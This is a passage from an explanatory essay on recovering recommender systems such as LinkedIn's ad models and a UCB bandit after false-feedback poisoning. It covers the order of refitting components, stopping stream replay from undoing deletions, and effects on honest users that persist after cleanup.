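*Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that attackers can plant data that makes some approximate removal methods much slower. An operator who relies on such a method should set a time limit and be ready to retrain instead. On present evidence, approximate removal is a useful repair until the next full retraining, if the operator checks the promoted item and its neighbours afterwards.

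### Repairing the parts in the right order

The operator should repair the shared component first, then the parts fitted on top of it. At LinkedIn, the small model for each ad learns only what the shared fixed effects leave unexplained. Suppose honest people click an ad 4.7% of the time, which is a score of −3, but false feedback has raised the fixed effects' score to −2. The ad's model then learns from honest clicks to subtract 1. If the operator restores the fixed effects to −3 without refitting the ad's model, the total becomes −4, and the predicted click rate drops to 1.8%.

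A normal retraining at LinkedIn avoids this because it produces new starting points for the small models. The danger is greater when someone restores only the fixed effects in an emergency. After repairing them, the operator should refit the models for ads or other items, then the users' weights, and finally the starting value for new users. Velox stores recent predictions to save time, so a rollback must also clear these, or some listeners will keep getting the manipulated model's choices.

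Deleting false clicks from the stored copy of feedback used for batch retraining leaves them in the separate live stream. Systems that replay recent feedback from that stream after a batch update, as Lambda Learner does, can therefore undo the whole repair.

For example, suppose a new ad receives false feedback at noon, and the operator deletes that feedback from the log at three o'clock. Retraining finishes that evening and restores the ad's weight to 0.5. The system then replays the afternoon's stream, which still contains the false feedback. In the earlier illustration, one batch of such feedback cut a new ad's weight from 0.5 to about zero, so the replay would do the same damage within minutes. The operator might mistake it for a new attack.

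To prevent this, the operator can keep a single list of rejected events and have both the batch job and the stream check events against it. The list must exist before retraining starts. The operator can compare the ad's weight before and after the replay to see whether the filter worked.

### What the operator can't subtract

A manipulated model also determines what honest people see and can react to. Suppose an attack gets a song recommended 50,000 times, and 10,000 honest listeners like it. Another song, which the attack displaced, gets 3,000 likes from 10,000 recommendations. After the operator deletes the false ratings, the promoted song is still far ahead on total likes, even though only 20% of the people who heard it liked it, compared with 30% for the other song. The operator shouldn't delete the remaining likes, because they are genuine, but a model that uses likes per recommendation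 will be less distorted than one that uses totals.

Algorithms that deliberately try uncertain options can recover on their own after the operator deletes the false feedback. In the earlier attack on UCB, fake ratings lowered a film's average from 0.8 to 0.2 after 346 showings. Deleting them returns the average to 0.8, and the film still has a bonus of 0.30 because so few people have seen it. The promoted film has had hundreds of thousands of showings, so its bonus is close to zero, and UCB starts showing the better film again at once. Recovery may be harder in other cases. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that researchers understand data removal much less well for bandit learning than for ordinary models. A service without an exploration bonus could temporarily recommend displaced items more often to collect the missing feedback, though some recommendations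 would be slightly worse.

People may also have formed habits in the meantime. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They found that the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and that people kept following these accounts after switching the algorithm off. The experiment didn't involve false feedback, but an attack that changed what people saw for several weeks could have similarly lasting effects.

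If users followed accounts because the attack promoted them, those follows would remain in the cleaned log as honest feedback, and a retrained model would learn from them. The operator could tell affected users which accounts or songs the attack promoted and offer to remove them. If users choose to keep them, the model should treat that preference like any other.
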